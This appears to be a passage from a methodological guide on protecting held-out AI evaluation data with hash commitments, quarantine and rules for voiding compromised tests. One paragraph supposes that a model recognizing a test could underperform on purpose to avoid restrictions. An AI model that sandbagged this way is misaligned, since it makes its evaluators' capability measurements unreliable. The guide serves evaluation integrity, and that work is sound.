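3. To open one item, the evaluator releases the item, its salt, its position and one sibling hash for each level of the tree.
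4. A checker hashes the item, joins the result with the first sibling, hashes again, and continues up to the top. The final hash should equal the published root.

A hash tree over 400 items has nine levels (log₂ 400, rounded up), so a checker needs nine sibling hashes, or 288 bytes, to check one item, and the other 399 stay secret. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) notes that if someone has altered the item, the recomputed root will almost certainly differ from the published one.

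To trace a mismatch, the evaluator rebuilds the tree from the current files and compares it with a stored copy of the original. At each level, only the hash on the path to the altered item differs, so the evaluator can find the item by following the differing hashes nine steps down from the root. This works only if the evaluator kept the original leaf hashes. An evaluator who kept only the root can tell that something among the 400 items has changed, but not which item.

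### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | In the 400-item evaluation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash mismatch | The file for one batch no longer gives the published hash | Recompute from an untouched copy, then use the tree to find the item |
| Missing or predictable salt | The evaluator hashed each answer with no salt, or used the date as the salt | Inspect the salts at the opening and try to guess items from the published hashes |
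| Late timestamp | The evaluator sealed the plan after the first scores came in | Compare the timestamp with the earliest record of any result |
| Rival commitments | The evaluator sealed several plans and opened the one that passed | Look for a complete, numbered register of commitments |
| Uncommitted grader | The hashes cover the items but not the scoring program | Look for a published hash of the scoring program, then rerun it on the stored answers |
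| Broken promise | The developer trained on the items after agreeing not to | No hash check exists, so look for evidence of leakage |

Recomputing the hash detects only the first of these failures. A commitment with a bad salt still opens correctly, as does one the evaluator made too late.

A missing salt also can't be fixed after publication. Once the evaluator has published unsalted hashes, anyone may have guessed the answers, and publishing a salted version later doesn't withdraw the first. The evaluator has to treat the answers as exposed from the day the first version was published.

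### Late seals and rival seals

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) discloses a late seal in detail. The study measured how often a small language model makes mistakes while processing a ledger of 400 records, and one test compared its error rate before and after step 200. Serval registered a different criterion at 16:21 on 12 August 2026, then replaced it with the before-and-after test at 17:40 because three early runs had suggested the change. The formal seal followed at 21:47, after someone had read the table of results.

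The times come from the project's git history, and Serval points out that the author's own computer sets those dates. Serval therefore describes the test as developed on preliminary data rather than preregistered. The finding may still be right, because the rise in errors also appears in the 17 runs that nobody had seen when the criterion changed (p = 0.0012) and on a second machine. Because the seal came late, readers have to rely on this evidence rather than on the registration.

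Rival commitments are harder to spot because every check on the opened one succeeds. Suppose an evaluator seals ten plans on ten obscure web pages and later mentions only one that passed. If each plan has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 40 percent of the time.

A register of commitments helps if the evaluator has to use it. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, a commitment can carry a series name and a sequence number, and a server signs a receipt with the registration time. If an evaluator announces a single series in advance and then opens number 7, readers can ask what happened to the first six, but not about a second series they don't know exists.

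*STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) closed this gap for statistical tests on shared data. Researchers receive only encrypted data. They can compute a test on it, but a group of servers has to cooperate to decrypt the result. The servers add every result to a public log, so a researcher can't learn the outcome of a test without leaving an entry. The design assumes that the data's owner doesn't collude with the researchers, since an owner with the unencrypted data could tell them privately which tests will succeed. An evaluator who writes the test items is in the same position as that owner.

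### The uncommitted grader

Scores on a fixed set of items can still change if the scoring program can change. Serval's first program gave each line of the model's output a single label, chosen in a fixed order of priority. If the model had lost count of the records, the program recorded only a counting error and ignored any other mistake on that line. In one condition, this hid 38 of 43 errors in processing the current record. Adding text to the prompt therefore seemed to reduce those errors, with p = 0.0002 on one machine. After an external review, Serval scored each type of error separately, and the p-value for the same comparison became 0.71.

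Serval had good reason to replace the program and discloses that the change came after the original data. But someone with worse motives could have kept the first program or written a third.

How a program extracts answers from a model's text can also change a result. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied whether language models improve their answers by revising them. A program extracted each final answer and counted unreadable ones as wrong. With one set of prompts, many revised answers were unreadable, so revision appeared to do harm. With another set, first answers were unreadable more often than revised ones, so revision appeared to help. Where the program could read both answers, the effect was small and barely differed between the two sets of prompts. After seeing the first failures, Chen and colleagues also added a rule about which results to admit, which they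 list as a limitation.

In the 400-item evaluation, the 302 correct answers are six above the minimum, so regrading seven of them as wrong would reverse the verdict. The evaluator should therefore seal the scoring program, the rule for extracting answers and the software versions along with the items.

### Promises that no hash can check

If a developer trains on the items after promising not to, the sealed file remains unchanged and every hash still matches. Evidence of the breach has to come from the same logs and tests as for any other leak, which is one reason disputes over developers' access to benchmark items are hard to settle.

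Checking such a promise directly would require a record of the training, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes one. For each training document, the scheme stores a secure hash of the whole text and a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens (the word fragments a model reads). An evaluator could in principle hash the runs in a test question and search for them in that record. The search would miss a paraphrase that shared no run of L tokens with the original. The developer would also have to agree to the recording, and the search would not detect any training that went unrecorded.

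Panossian concedes a similar gap. The seals protect the declared run, but they can't rule out extra requests to the model elsewhere by a dishonest experimenter, because the company that runs the model doesn't publicly sign its responses.

### Harmless mismatches

Many hash mismatches have ordinary causes. Windows ends each line of text with two bytes and Linux with one, and some programs convert between them automatically. A text editor may add an invisible marker at the start of a file or store an accented letter differently. Compressing the same files twice can produce two different archives, because the archive may record the time.

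An evaluator can show that a mismatch is harmless by finding a conversion, such as a change of line endings, that reproduces the committed hash exactly. A match means the evaluator has recovered the committed file. The evaluator can try a hundred conversions, because the chance that a wrong one matches by luck is negligible. File length can suggest which conversion to try. For example, a 3,000-line file grows by 3,000 bytes when someone converts it from Linux to Windows line endings.

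After recovering the original file, the evaluator still has to compare it with the current version and find out which one the model and the scoring program used. If the two differ only in line endings, the scores should stand, provided the logs show that the model received the same questions. If the recovered file has a different answer to item 212, someone has changed that answer and the scoring may have used the wrong one. In that case the hash mismatch reflects a real change in content, even though the original has survived. If no conversion or backup reproduces the hash, it is only a guess that line endings caused the mismatch.

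Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, reports a harmless mismatch. On 9 August he collected 144 conversations with Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic. An attempt to replay the run from its source files failed because the files had Windows line endings and the stored versions did not. He recalculated the scores from the saved responses without querying the model again, and kept records of the failure and the recovery.

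An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by fixing the format before hashing. Panossian publishes the sealed plan's exact length, 101,629 bytes, and the type of line ending it uses. The numerical results have their own hash in addition to the compressed file's, so they can still be verified if they are compressed again.

### SPECFORM's three abandoned seals

Panossian and Bronder each describe what they did when a seal or a run failed. Both accounts are single-author preprints from August 2026 that rely heavily on the author's own records, so they provide little evidence of how common such failures are. They are useful because they include causes and times that most papers leave out.

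Panossian's study, SPECFORM, tested whether the layout of a written theory affects how language models turn it into a program. Two models received the same statements, either as ordinary prose or as labelled instructions. In each of 16 pairs of slots, a virtual coin toss decided which slot got which layout. To make the tosses unpredictable, Panossian used a public randomness beacon, run by the US standards institute NIST, that publishes a signed random number every minute.

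Panossian first sealed the plan and all the software, and named one beacon number, or pulse, due about two hours later. Once the pulse appeared, a program hashed it together with the seal, and the first 16 bits of the result decided the tosses. The rules allowed no second pulse and no redraw. The final seal is timestamped 17:33 UTC on 7 August and the pulse is from 19:28, so no result that depended on the tosses could have existed when Panossian sealed the plan, which a timestamp alone could not show.

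It took four attempts to get that far.

| Seal | Beacon pulse | How far it got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1890078 | Sealed and timestamped | A check right after sealing couldn't find a required file |
| 2 | 1890499 | Sealed and timestamped | The computer went to sleep 29 minutes before the pulse and woke after the deadline |
| 3 | 1891397 | Coin tosses drawn, all 320 model requests made | The command for the next stage couldn't run |
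| 4 | 1894079 | Completed | – |

The annexes give pulse numbers instead of dates for the three abandoned seals. If the beacon missed no pulses, counting back one minute per pulse from the fourth seal puts all three on 5 August, at about 00:47, 07:48 and 22:46 UTC.

Panossian wrote a dated record of each failure, timestamped it before starting again, and included its hash in the next seal. Nobody can delete a failed attempt without breaking the seal that followed it. Linking the records this way is also a good defence against the suspicion of rival commitments that four seals for one study would otherwise raise.

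The first two attempts failed before the coin tosses existed, so there was nothing to select on. The third is less clear-cut because the models had already written all 320 programs, and anyone with access could have analysed them. Panossian reports that the 2,931 preserved files from that attempt include no results, but this doesn't rule out that someone computed results elsewhere. SPECFORM's final run supported neither hypothesis, which one wouldn't expect if someone had kept resealing until the data looked good. But Panossian admits that lessons from the earlier attempts could have shaped the design and thresholds of the fourth.

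### Bronder's closed runs

Bronder tested whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to repeat an unsupported claim when it arrives as tool output than when it arrives as plain text. Before each of his two preregistered studies, he committed to a secret random seed, a starting value for the run's random choices. He revealed each seed afterwards so that a replay could rebuild the run.

On 13 August, the first run of one study stopped after three requests in a row got no response. The first run of the other study stopped in the same way the next day. That run also had a bad seed, because a defect in how PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, generated it produced 32 zero bytes instead of random ones.

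A commitment to 32 zeros is perfectly binding and would have opened without an error, but it isn't secret, because zeros are among the first values anyone would try. A predictable salt fails in the same way, and someone has to look at the value itself to notice either problem.

Bronder closed both runs and counted none of their trials. He tested the connection separately, registered new specifications with fresh seeds and new identifiers, and completed each replacement on the same day as the failure. One replacement met its registered criterion and the other didn't.

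No answers had come back when the runs were closed, so the decision to close them was outcome-blind, meaning that whoever made it couldn't know how it would change the result. But Bronder warns that requests may have reached Anthropic even though no response came back. This hardly matters for his made-up colour codes. In a test with secret items, though, the three requests might have given the developer three questions, so the evaluator would need new items as well as a new seed.

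He also searched his whole archive for traces of earlier contact with the model and listed 20 runs, pilots and failed attempts. The archive is still private, so outsiders can't check the seeds or the registrations. SPECFORM offers stronger evidence on this point because anyone can verify its timestamps.

### Should every failed check count as a compromise?

SPECFORM comes with a nine-step guide for outsiders who want to verify it. If any step fails, Panossian tells them to conclude that the chain is broken rather than that the discrepancy is harmless. The main argument for such a strict rule is that people who judge how serious a fault is after seeing the scores will be tempted to call it trivial when they like the scores and fatal when they don't. Panossian therefore planned to decide whether the run was valid before considering whether it supported the hypotheses.

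A second argument for a strict rule is that outsiders can't see motives. Someone who tampered with a file will blame a clerical error, just as someone who made one would. Under a strict rule, readers don't have to decide whether to believe that explanation.

The objection is that the rule discards good data. The faults in these two preprints were a missing file, a sleeping computer, a broken connection, a scripting defect and a problem with line endings, and as far as anyone can tell, none of them distorted an answer. Adding checks makes this worse, because each check can fail spuriously. SPECFORM's software re-verified the same timestamp files in each of 1,280 program runs. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a spurious failure, the chance of at least one would be about 72 percent. Three runs failed this way, and Panossian repeated them instead of discarding that part of the study.

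Starting again also has drawbacks, because hand-written items are scarce and the model may change between runs. In Bronder's experiments, the share of false claims that the model repeated from a tool fell from 14 in 24 to 7 in 24 over four days, under the same model name. The drop could be chance (p is 0.080 or 0.021, depending on the test), but a rerun may well measure something slightly different from the run it replaces.

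A strict rule can create the bias it is supposed to prevent, because an evaluator who dislikes a result can search a long list of checks for a clerical fault and cite the rule to void the analysis. Finishing every check before anyone sees the scores prevents this.

The objection is much weaker if a failed check leads first to a halt and the plan lists the harmless causes in advance, along with the proof each one requires. Panossian recommends a similar approach for future studies, with a preregistered limit on retries after computer faults and hashes to confirm that nothing else changed. Under such a plan, reproducing the committed hash resolves a line-ending mismatch. A missing timestamp counts as a compromise even if the reason is innocent, because a later stamp can't prove an earlier date.

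Some sound data will still be lost. An honest evaluator may have overwritten the only original copy and be unable to prove that the change was trivial. A rule that accepted this evaluator's data would probably also accept data from someone who had altered the answers and deleted the evidence.

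## What quarantine covers and who controls it

Evaluators who suspect a compromise should first keep everything, because losing an original can leave even an honest evaluator without proof. During a quarantine, investigators may examine the affected data, but nobody may use them to support a claim or improve a system until someone has decided the data's status.

Other responses commit the evaluator to more than quarantine does. Deletion destroys the evidence. Excluding results from the analysis means they won't count, even if the files are kept. Retiring a benchmark ends its use for new claims, although old scores may remain valid. Public disclosure can't be undone, and if a notice names the leaked items, every developer can learn which ones to look for. An evaluator can announce a quarantine without naming the items.

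### Why keep suspect data

Investigators need the original records to find out what happened. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, studied which of its stored notes a language model double-checks before acting. Some requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and included a line meant to switch off a web-search tool. Under the account's default settings, naming the tool switched it on.

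Prompted by an unexpectedly high bill, Nakayashiki read the models' stored explanations and found web addresses in 83 of the 876 from the six models with the clearest signs of added text. Web text is leakage only if it concerns the held-out items, but the handling is the same either way. Nakayashiki quarantined all 2,100 trials of the confirmatory run, used none of them to estimate a result, and repeated the run.

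The preserved records also led to a better safeguard. In a fixed design, each combination of model and prompt should produce the same number of input tokens every time, and the correct counts are known from earlier runs. A program now compares the counts and invalidates the run at the first deviation. This check would miss added text that left the count unchanged or that was already there during the trial run.

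Keeping the data also lets other people check the decision. Once a run has been deleted, they cannot tell whether it was faulty or only had an unwelcome result. If the suspicion proves false, the evaluator can release the data from quarantine, provided nobody has used them in the meantime to adjust the system or the analysis.

### Choosing the unit

The smallest unit that evaluators can quarantine is a single item. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four preregistered studies of a language model tuned for longevity research, identified seven rows whose answers someone could have recovered from a mistaken upload. The models still ran on those rows, but the paper excluded the rows from its analysis and disclosed the exclusion. Quarantining single items works if access logs or item-level hashes show which items are affected, and if the items are independent of one another.

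Held-out items are often related, so the evaluator needs to quarantine a family of similar ones. The difficulty is choosing what defines the family. *KinyaMed* (2026) documents a text corpus whose makers kept whole families of examples out of training. Even so, all 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase that also appeared in training, and the correct label depended on the phrase. People checked only the figures for identical texts and shared families, which were both accurately reported as zero. The project's manifest had recorded the phrase overlap from the first commit, but nobody had read that field.

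Quarantine should cover the whole batch if someone opened its file and nobody can tell which items they read. In the 400-item evaluation, one unexplained login could expose all 50 items in a batch.

A run is the right unit to quarantine if the items are sound but something went wrong while the models answered. In Nakayashiki's faulty run, six of the fifteen models didn't go through OpenRouter and had exactly the expected token counts, so a narrower quarantine could have kept their results. But two of the other nine models had received a constant number of extra tokens without any search charge, and Nakayashiki never fully explained why. Repeating the whole run avoided judging each model separately.

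### When a model loses its held-out status

Researchers who hold out models instead of test items can also lose a model to a compromise. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested whether AI agents that can edit business databases make damaging changes on every attempt at a task or only on some. Khurdi developed the test on four models and held out three others, which had no contact with the harness before the confirmatory runs. Under the preregistration, if the harness is fixed after a held-out model has run, that model no longer counts as held out, and that part of the study restarts on a fresh model. Khurdi named one replacement in advance.

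The rule guards against information flowing from the model to the people who build the test. Suppose a held-out model words its refusals in a way that the scoring program doesn't recognize. If the researchers see this and change the program, they have partly fitted the test to that model, and a second run on the same model would no longer be independent of the first.

The proposed LLM Olympiad has a milder rule: the organisers patch a scoring bug and rerun every entry. This may be enough for a ranking by organisers who have no entry of their own. Khurdi proposed the hypotheses and built the harness that tested them, so a fix could more easily favour the expected answer. But the stricter rule wastes models, because it applies even when the fix only clears a full disk. With only one named replacement, a second fix would leave the study without a planned substitute. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking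 by Preregistering for the Next LLM* preregistered a class of future models instead. A study that does this should also set the order of replacements in advance.

### Everything derived from the data

Quarantine also needs to cover files derived from the original items. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognize songs in concert recordings. Each row of data paired two performances, and the same performance could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. Meiklejohn's rule is that derived files inherit the role of their sources. A threshold set using test recordings, or a list of candidates ranked using them, carries information from the test set.

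The project removed 1,120 derived files: 51 arrays of harmonic features, 153 variants of features for improvised passages, 320 sliding-window variants, 325 track summaries and 271 other feature files. The purge covered both an overlap between training and test data and a faulty rule that misclassified long composed passages as improvisation, so the total isn't a count of leaked files. The surviving audit doesn't contain enough information to assign every file to one failure or the other. A quarantine record with a reason for each file would have preserved that information. Meiklejohn also gives no before-and-after results, so the purge illustrates the rule but not how much harm the files would have done.

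To trace derived data, the evaluator lists every file computed from the quarantined data, then every file computed from those, until no new ones turn up. The list should include caches, tuned prompts, thresholds and graders. It should also include decisions people made after reading the results, such as dropping very short tracks because they lowered the score. An AI agent that reads an evaluation report and proposes the next version passes on information in the same way.

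Matching values don't show that a file is clean. One check in Meiklejohn's project compared a number in a manifest with a number recomputed from a cache. The two matched only because both came from the same contaminated computation. An independent check has to start from data outside that computation.

An investigation can create derived data. In the 400-item evaluation, the evaluator rescores by hand the batch with 48 correct answers. If this leads to changes in the scoring program, the new program is partly based on suspect data, and using it on the other seven batches would let that data affect their scores. The evaluator should keep the sealed program for the registered analysis and report any revised scores separately.

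Meiklejohn limits the quarantine to the claim, the system and any later versions that learned from the result. Someone who has used a recording to tune a song recognizer can't use it in a confirmatory test of that recognizer or its successors, even after starting a new branch of the code. The recording can still serve an unrelated study of crowd noise.

### Compromised for one model, sound for another

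A leak compromises an item only for models that could have seen it, so a quarantine record should list pairs of items and models. An item posted on a forum in June may be compromised for a model trained in August but still usable for one whose training ended in March, if the older model answers without internet access.

*PentestEval* (2025), which tests how well language models carry out simulated break-ins, sorts its tasks in a similar way. It compares tasks based on flaws that became public before a model's training cutoff with tasks based on later or undisclosed flaws, so the same task can fall into different groups for different models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) tested models on questions from the university entrance exam immediately after their release, but a developer can include those questions in the training data of any later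 model.

The evaluator often can't verify a model's training cutoff or the date an item leaked. Developers report their own cutoffs, and a later round of training may add newer material. A forum post shows when an item became public, but people may have shared it privately before that. If the dates are uncertain, the evaluator should quarantine the item for every model version finished after the earliest date the item could have leaked.

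### The procedure, step by step

Evaluators and exam boards have documented some of these steps. Others are inferences from the reasons for quarantine, as marked.

1. Stop access (documented). The evaluator blocks access to the affected items and pauses any run that uses them. St. George's University's *Compromised Integrity of an Examination* requires staff to abandon a planned exam if students have gained access to it before the delivery date.
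2. Copy and hash the current state (documented). When two of Nakayashiki's later runs broke off, the partial output went into an archive and the runs restarted from empty folders. An empty folder matters because evaluation software may reuse old answers. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the manual for the institute's Inspect software, a retry tries to reuse completed samples from the interrupted run.
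3. Log who saw what (documented). Meiklejohn's project permanently records which system version and scoring policy each opened evaluation has touched. The log should include accidental views. Nakayashiki, for example, discloses that a reviewer printed one confirmatory result while checking something else.
4. Trace derived data (documented). The evaluator quarantines these files too, and notes the reason for each.
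5. Assign an outcome-blind decision-maker (inferred). This person receives the evidence about the suspected compromise without the scores.
6. Set a deadline (inferred). Without one, an evaluator could leave an inconvenient batch in quarantine forever, which amounts to excluding it without having to justify the exclusion. The plan also has to cover a missed deadline. Removal is the safer default, but someone who wants the batch gone could then simply stall.
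7. Record the release or permanent removal (documented). In Inspect, an edit to a score can carry an author and a reason, and the software keeps the original value. Khurdi lists the identifiers of a batch ruined by a provider's rate limits and of the clean run that replaced it.

Inspect's edit history helps only if the file is genuine. UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. The evaluator therefore still needs the hash from the second step. By default, Inspect stores the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail. An evaluator who may need the rest has to turn on full logging before the run.

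### Keeping the decision blind

At St. George's University, a course director who learns after an exam that it was compromised can invalidate it before the scores are final, but has to consult a review committee and get the dean's approval. Involving several people makes a self-serving decision harder, but they may all know the scores.

Under Khurdi's preregistration, any combination of model and task was invalid if more than 20 percent of its runs ended in errors, and had to be rerun. Two confirmatory combinations exceeded the limit, with error rates of 56 and 38 percent, and Khurdi kept both. Khurdi discloses the breach and explains that dropping them would have raised one of the main figures, the chance that a single run misses damage, from 0.575 to 0.625. Keeping them was the less flattering choice, but the plan called for a rerun, and someone who hadn't seen the results would have had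 less reason to depart from it.

Blinding is harder if the scores raised the suspicion. In the 400-item evaluation, everyone involved already knows which batch looks suspicious and how close the total is to the minimum. The evaluator could give an outsider the access logs and recitation tests for all eight batches under neutral labels, and a written standard for what counts as a leak. The outsider then wouldn't know which batch had prompted the inquiry. Transcripts would have to be left out of this review because they show how well the model did.

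The system's developer shouldn't hold the only quarantined copy or make the decision, since it has an interest in the outcome. It should still be able to submit evidence, especially if it holds the access logs.

### How a medical licensing exam handled suspect scores

Exam organisers make similar decisions about people's scores. In January 2024, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) reported a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal and noted that such patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content. It invalidated the scores of a group of examinees and required new exams, according to NRMP (2024), the organisation that matches medical graduates with hospital training posts. The body that certifies foreign graduates then stopped counting the invalidated scores, so the decision also affected a status based on them. Under USMLE's *Policies and Procedures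 Regarding the Validity of Passing Level Scores* (2024), an attempt whose result had not yet been released appears as "Score Not Available" unless the examinee gets the decision overturned. One examinee sued, but a federal court denied the motion, according to MedBound Times' *USMLE Cheating Scandal Involving Nepali Students*. Exam boards don't necessarily need proof of cheating to cancel a score. ABEM's *Exam Score Invalidation Policy* (2026) lets the US board for emergency physicians do so on a good-faith doubt about validity. Withdrawing questions is a separate decision. Zara's *Defining Item Compromise* (2006) distinguishes exposure from compromise, so a question that people have seen may still work.

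### One leaked item and ten that share its method

Suppose someone posts one of the 400 items online with a worked solution, early enough for the model to have trained on it, and ten other items can be solved by the same method. The model's total is six correct answers above the minimum. The leaked item alone can add at most one correct answer, too few to change the verdict. All eleven together could add enough to change it, so the verdict may depend on whether the quarantine covers only the leaked item or all eleven.

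Quarantining the leaked item's whole batch would work poorly. The evaluator shuffled the items before dividing them, so on average only 10 × 49/399, or about 1.2, of the ten related items are in that batch. The evaluator would set aside about 48 unrelated items and miss nearly nine related ones.

A better approach is to ask whether the model could have learned the method without the leak. If the method is in textbooks, the leak revealed little about the other ten items, and they can stay. If the item's writer invented the method for this test, the worked solution compromises all eleven items. Angulo and colleagues treat leaks about single items and leaks about the population behind them as separate types, but one worked solution can cause both.

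Some evidence suggests that leaked answers don't automatically spoil the rest of a test. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, released 30 percent of its cases and kept the others private. It then built two systems to exploit the release, one with the reference recommendations in its prompt and one trained on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. But the split wasn't designed to test for solution methods shared between public and private cases. These systems mainly reproduced answers, and a stronger model might learn a method that also works on the private cases.

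The evaluator should therefore quarantine all eleven items at first. The decision-maker can release the ten if the method was public before the leak. A wide quarantine does little harm while it is reversible, but permanent removal can do a lot. The Indiana Department of Education's *Test Invalidation Guidance* warns that invalidating part of a school test may leave too few items to calculate a score, and that nobody can reverse an invalidation once it is submitted.

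"The same method" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. Most arithmetic problems share some method, so an evaluator who knows the scores could define the family to include mainly the items the model got right. To prevent this, the item writers can record the solution method for each item, and the evaluator can seal those labels along with the items. If there are no labels, two people who haven't seen the scores can sort the items independently, and the evaluator can quarantine any item that either of them puts in the family.

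## When a confirmatory analysis has to stop

Quarantine temporarily keeps suspect items out of use, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the registered test can be used to reach a verdict. In the 400-item evaluation, the outcome depends on that decision. The model passes with 302 correct answers on the full set, but without the suspicious batch it has 254 out of 350, below the 260 that a one-sided 5 percent test requires.

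### The argument for stopping

The case for voiding a compromised test runs as follows:

1. A test has its stated error rate only if the results had no influence on the data, the analysis or the decision to run and report it.
2. A compromise breaks that independence.
3. Nobody can say with certainty which part of the test the compromise affected.
4. Therefore no confirmatory claim may rest on the test.

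The first premise is that an error rate describes the evaluator's whole procedure. A 5 percent error rate means that the procedure, repeated many times on models that don't deserve to pass, would pass one in twenty. Suppose the evaluator would have found a reason to discard the worst batch if the total had come to 290. That procedure has two ways to pass a model, so its true error rate is higher than the stated 5 percent, even when the evaluator didn't need to discard anything. Rubin (2025) argues that inflated error rates matter only to people who judge tests by their error rates, and not in Karl Popper's approach, which centres on theories. That may be right for a psychologist testing a theory, but an evaluator who registered a 5 percent test has made the error rate part of the claim.

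The second premise conflates two kinds of damage. If items leak to the model, the arithmetic of the test is still correct, and 302 correct answers remain good evidence that the model can answer most of these 400 questions, but the evaluator can't generalize from them to others of the same kind. If results leak to an analyst, the arithmetic fails because the analyst can pick whichever version of the analysis looks best.

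Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels*, measured the second kind of damage. They studied programs that flag unusual molecules and networks. Training produces many versions of each program, and the makers of a widely used benchmark kept the version that scored best on the test answers. This raised the average score of 12 programs by 5.12 points compared with keeping the final version, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, even though none of the programs had trained on the test answers. The same two programs ranked highest under every selection rule, so a claim about which programs lead looks more reliable than a claim about how well they do. But the benchmark's makers had also used the test answers to choose the training settings, and the main comparison kept those settings, so even the ranking isn't free of leakage.

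The evaluator needs new items after a leak to the model, but if the leak was to an analyst, it may be enough for someone else to run the sealed program on the existing answers. Some leaks happen too late to do any damage.

The third premise requires more certainty than any evaluator has. No log records everything, so requiring certainty would void every test. The evaluator only needs to identify a set of items that includes every leaked one, even if many others in the set are sound. If an access log shows that one account opened one file, the 50 items in that file are such a set. Removing too many items makes the test less sensitive, but it doesn't bias the result as long as nobody used the scores to choose them.

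### Leaks that can only raise scores

A leak may also be harmless because it biases the result against the claim. Suppose the evaluator had registered the claim that the model's accuracy is below 60 percent, and the model got 210 of 400 items right (52.5 percent). If some items had leaked and helped the model, its accuracy without that help would have been even lower, so the finding still holds and is arguably stronger.

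A model that recognizes a test may also score lower. It may have memorized a leaked answer key that contained mistakes, or the answer to a question that the evaluator has since changed. It may refuse questions that look like a known test of dangerous knowledge. It could also do badly on purpose if it has learned that high scores on such a test lead to restrictions.

An experiment with drones gives some support to the usual assumption that leaked test data improves results. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained small neural networks to predict the flight of a 27-gram drone. For half of the networks, a quarter of the training data came from the flights used in the test. These networks had smaller errors in all six comparisons (two kinds of network, each predicting 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead), although the difference in the main comparison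 wasn't statistically clear. Such networks can't recognize a test, so the experiment doesn't establish whether leaks would also help a language model that might.

An evaluator who wants to keep a finding of low ability after a leak should look for signs that the leak lowered the model's score. If the model did worse on the leaked items than on the others, or its transcripts show it refusing or giving up early, the evaluator can no longer assume that the leak could only have raised the score. Without such signs the finding is reasonable, but the evaluator should state the assumption that the leak didn't lower the score.

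The argument supports halting a confirmatory analysis whenever someone establishes that the held-out data were compromised, but it supports voiding the analysis only if the evaluator can neither contain the damage nor show that it biases the result against the claim.

### Four verdicts

A halt can end in one of four ways.

| Verdict | Conditions | What the evaluator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as registered | Nothing reached the system or anyone able to change the test, or the leak could only have worked against the claim | The registered claim, with the incident disclosed |
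| Continue on the clean subset | A rule written before the results says which items to remove and how to adjust the pass mark, and records identify a set containing every affected item | The registered claim, based on the remaining items |
| Report as exploratory | The data still hold useful information, but the evaluator chose the remedy after seeing scores or can't contain the damage | A hypothesis for a later test |
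| Void and restart | The damage may reach the whole test, and a replacement batch is available | Nothing confirmatory from the first run, and the registered claim only if the new run passes |

An evaluator can combine the last two verdicts by publishing the spoiled run as exploratory and restarting. Clear labels help here. Modgil tags every result in the fluid-flow study as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. The post hoc tag applies even to sealed data if someone chose the analysis after seeing the results.

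Suppose the evaluator in the 400-item evaluation learns from the log that the developer opened the suspicious batch before the freeze. The registered plan has no rule for losing a batch, so the evaluator can't call the 302 out of 400 a confirmatory pass or the 254 out of 350 a confirmatory failure. The evaluator can write an exploratory report, restart the evaluation or do both. A one-sentence rule in the plan would have prevented this by requiring the evaluator to remove any batch that someone outside the evaluation team opened before the run and apply the same 5 percent test to the rest. How much the evaluator can conclude from the remaining items is a separate question about estimates and bounds.

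*HarnessSafe* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents that keep files and memory between sessions, has a written rule for failed runs. Each test case gets one scored attempt, and a valid attempt stands whatever its outcome. The researchers may replace an attempt only if it failed for a reason on a list drawn up beforehand, such as a bad credential or a lost connection, and only after they have repaired the cause. They keep every invalid attempt on record. Before calculating any scores, they assign each planned attempt to exactly one of six categories, including "execution-invalid" and "missing".

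*HarnessSafe* includes timeouts among the causes for replacing an attempt, which is risky because a model that is struggling with a task may be more likely to run out of time. Replacing timed-out attempts could therefore give weak models extra chances. A replacement rule is safest if the causes it lists are unrelated to the model's performance.

An evaluator can also void only part of a run. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for robots and similar agents, a language model repairs its skills in rounds until it stops improving, then takes an exam. When the model's provider began rejecting every session, the software recorded the empty replies as rounds without improvement, which ended one campaign's repairs too early. The operator noticed about two hours later and voided those rounds before anyone had seen that campaign's exam score. The records went into a separate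 folder, and the campaign resumed where it had left off and later took a new exam. A second campaign had already completed three genuine rounds without improvement, so its exam stood. This is a good example of a partial void because the error messages identified the affected rounds and the operator didn't yet know whom the decision would help.

### When the plan has no rule

Most plans run into a problem that nobody foresaw, and Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that researchers shouldn't treat every deviation as a fault. He lists five reasons to deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the preregistration, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis (a background assumption that the test relies on). A leak fits several of these, because every held-out test assumes that the data has stayed secret.

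Lakens judges a deviation by how it affects the validity of the inference and the severity of the test. His textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* explains that a test is more severe when it is more likely to prove a prediction wrong if it is wrong and right if it is right. He gives the example of a study whose plan did not anticipate that some participants might be too drunk to do the task properly. Most researchers would regard excluding them as an improvement. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) endorses this way of justifying preregistration.

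On this account, whether it is right to remove a batch depends on the reason. Removing a batch because a log shows that the developer opened it makes the test of high ability more severe, since a weak model loses the points it gained from that exposure. Removing a batch only because the model scored badly on it makes the test less severe.

Rubin argues that if researchers may change a preregistered procedure in response to their sample, even to make it more valid, the error rate rises by an unknown amount, because nobody can list the changes they would have made had the sample come out differently. He therefore rejects the idea that a preregistration can be "a plan, not a prison". He concludes that readers can judge the severity of a test that allows such changes no better than that of a test without a preregistration. The objection is hard to answer if the scores prompted the change, but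 much weaker if a server log did, because the log would have looked the same whatever the model answered.

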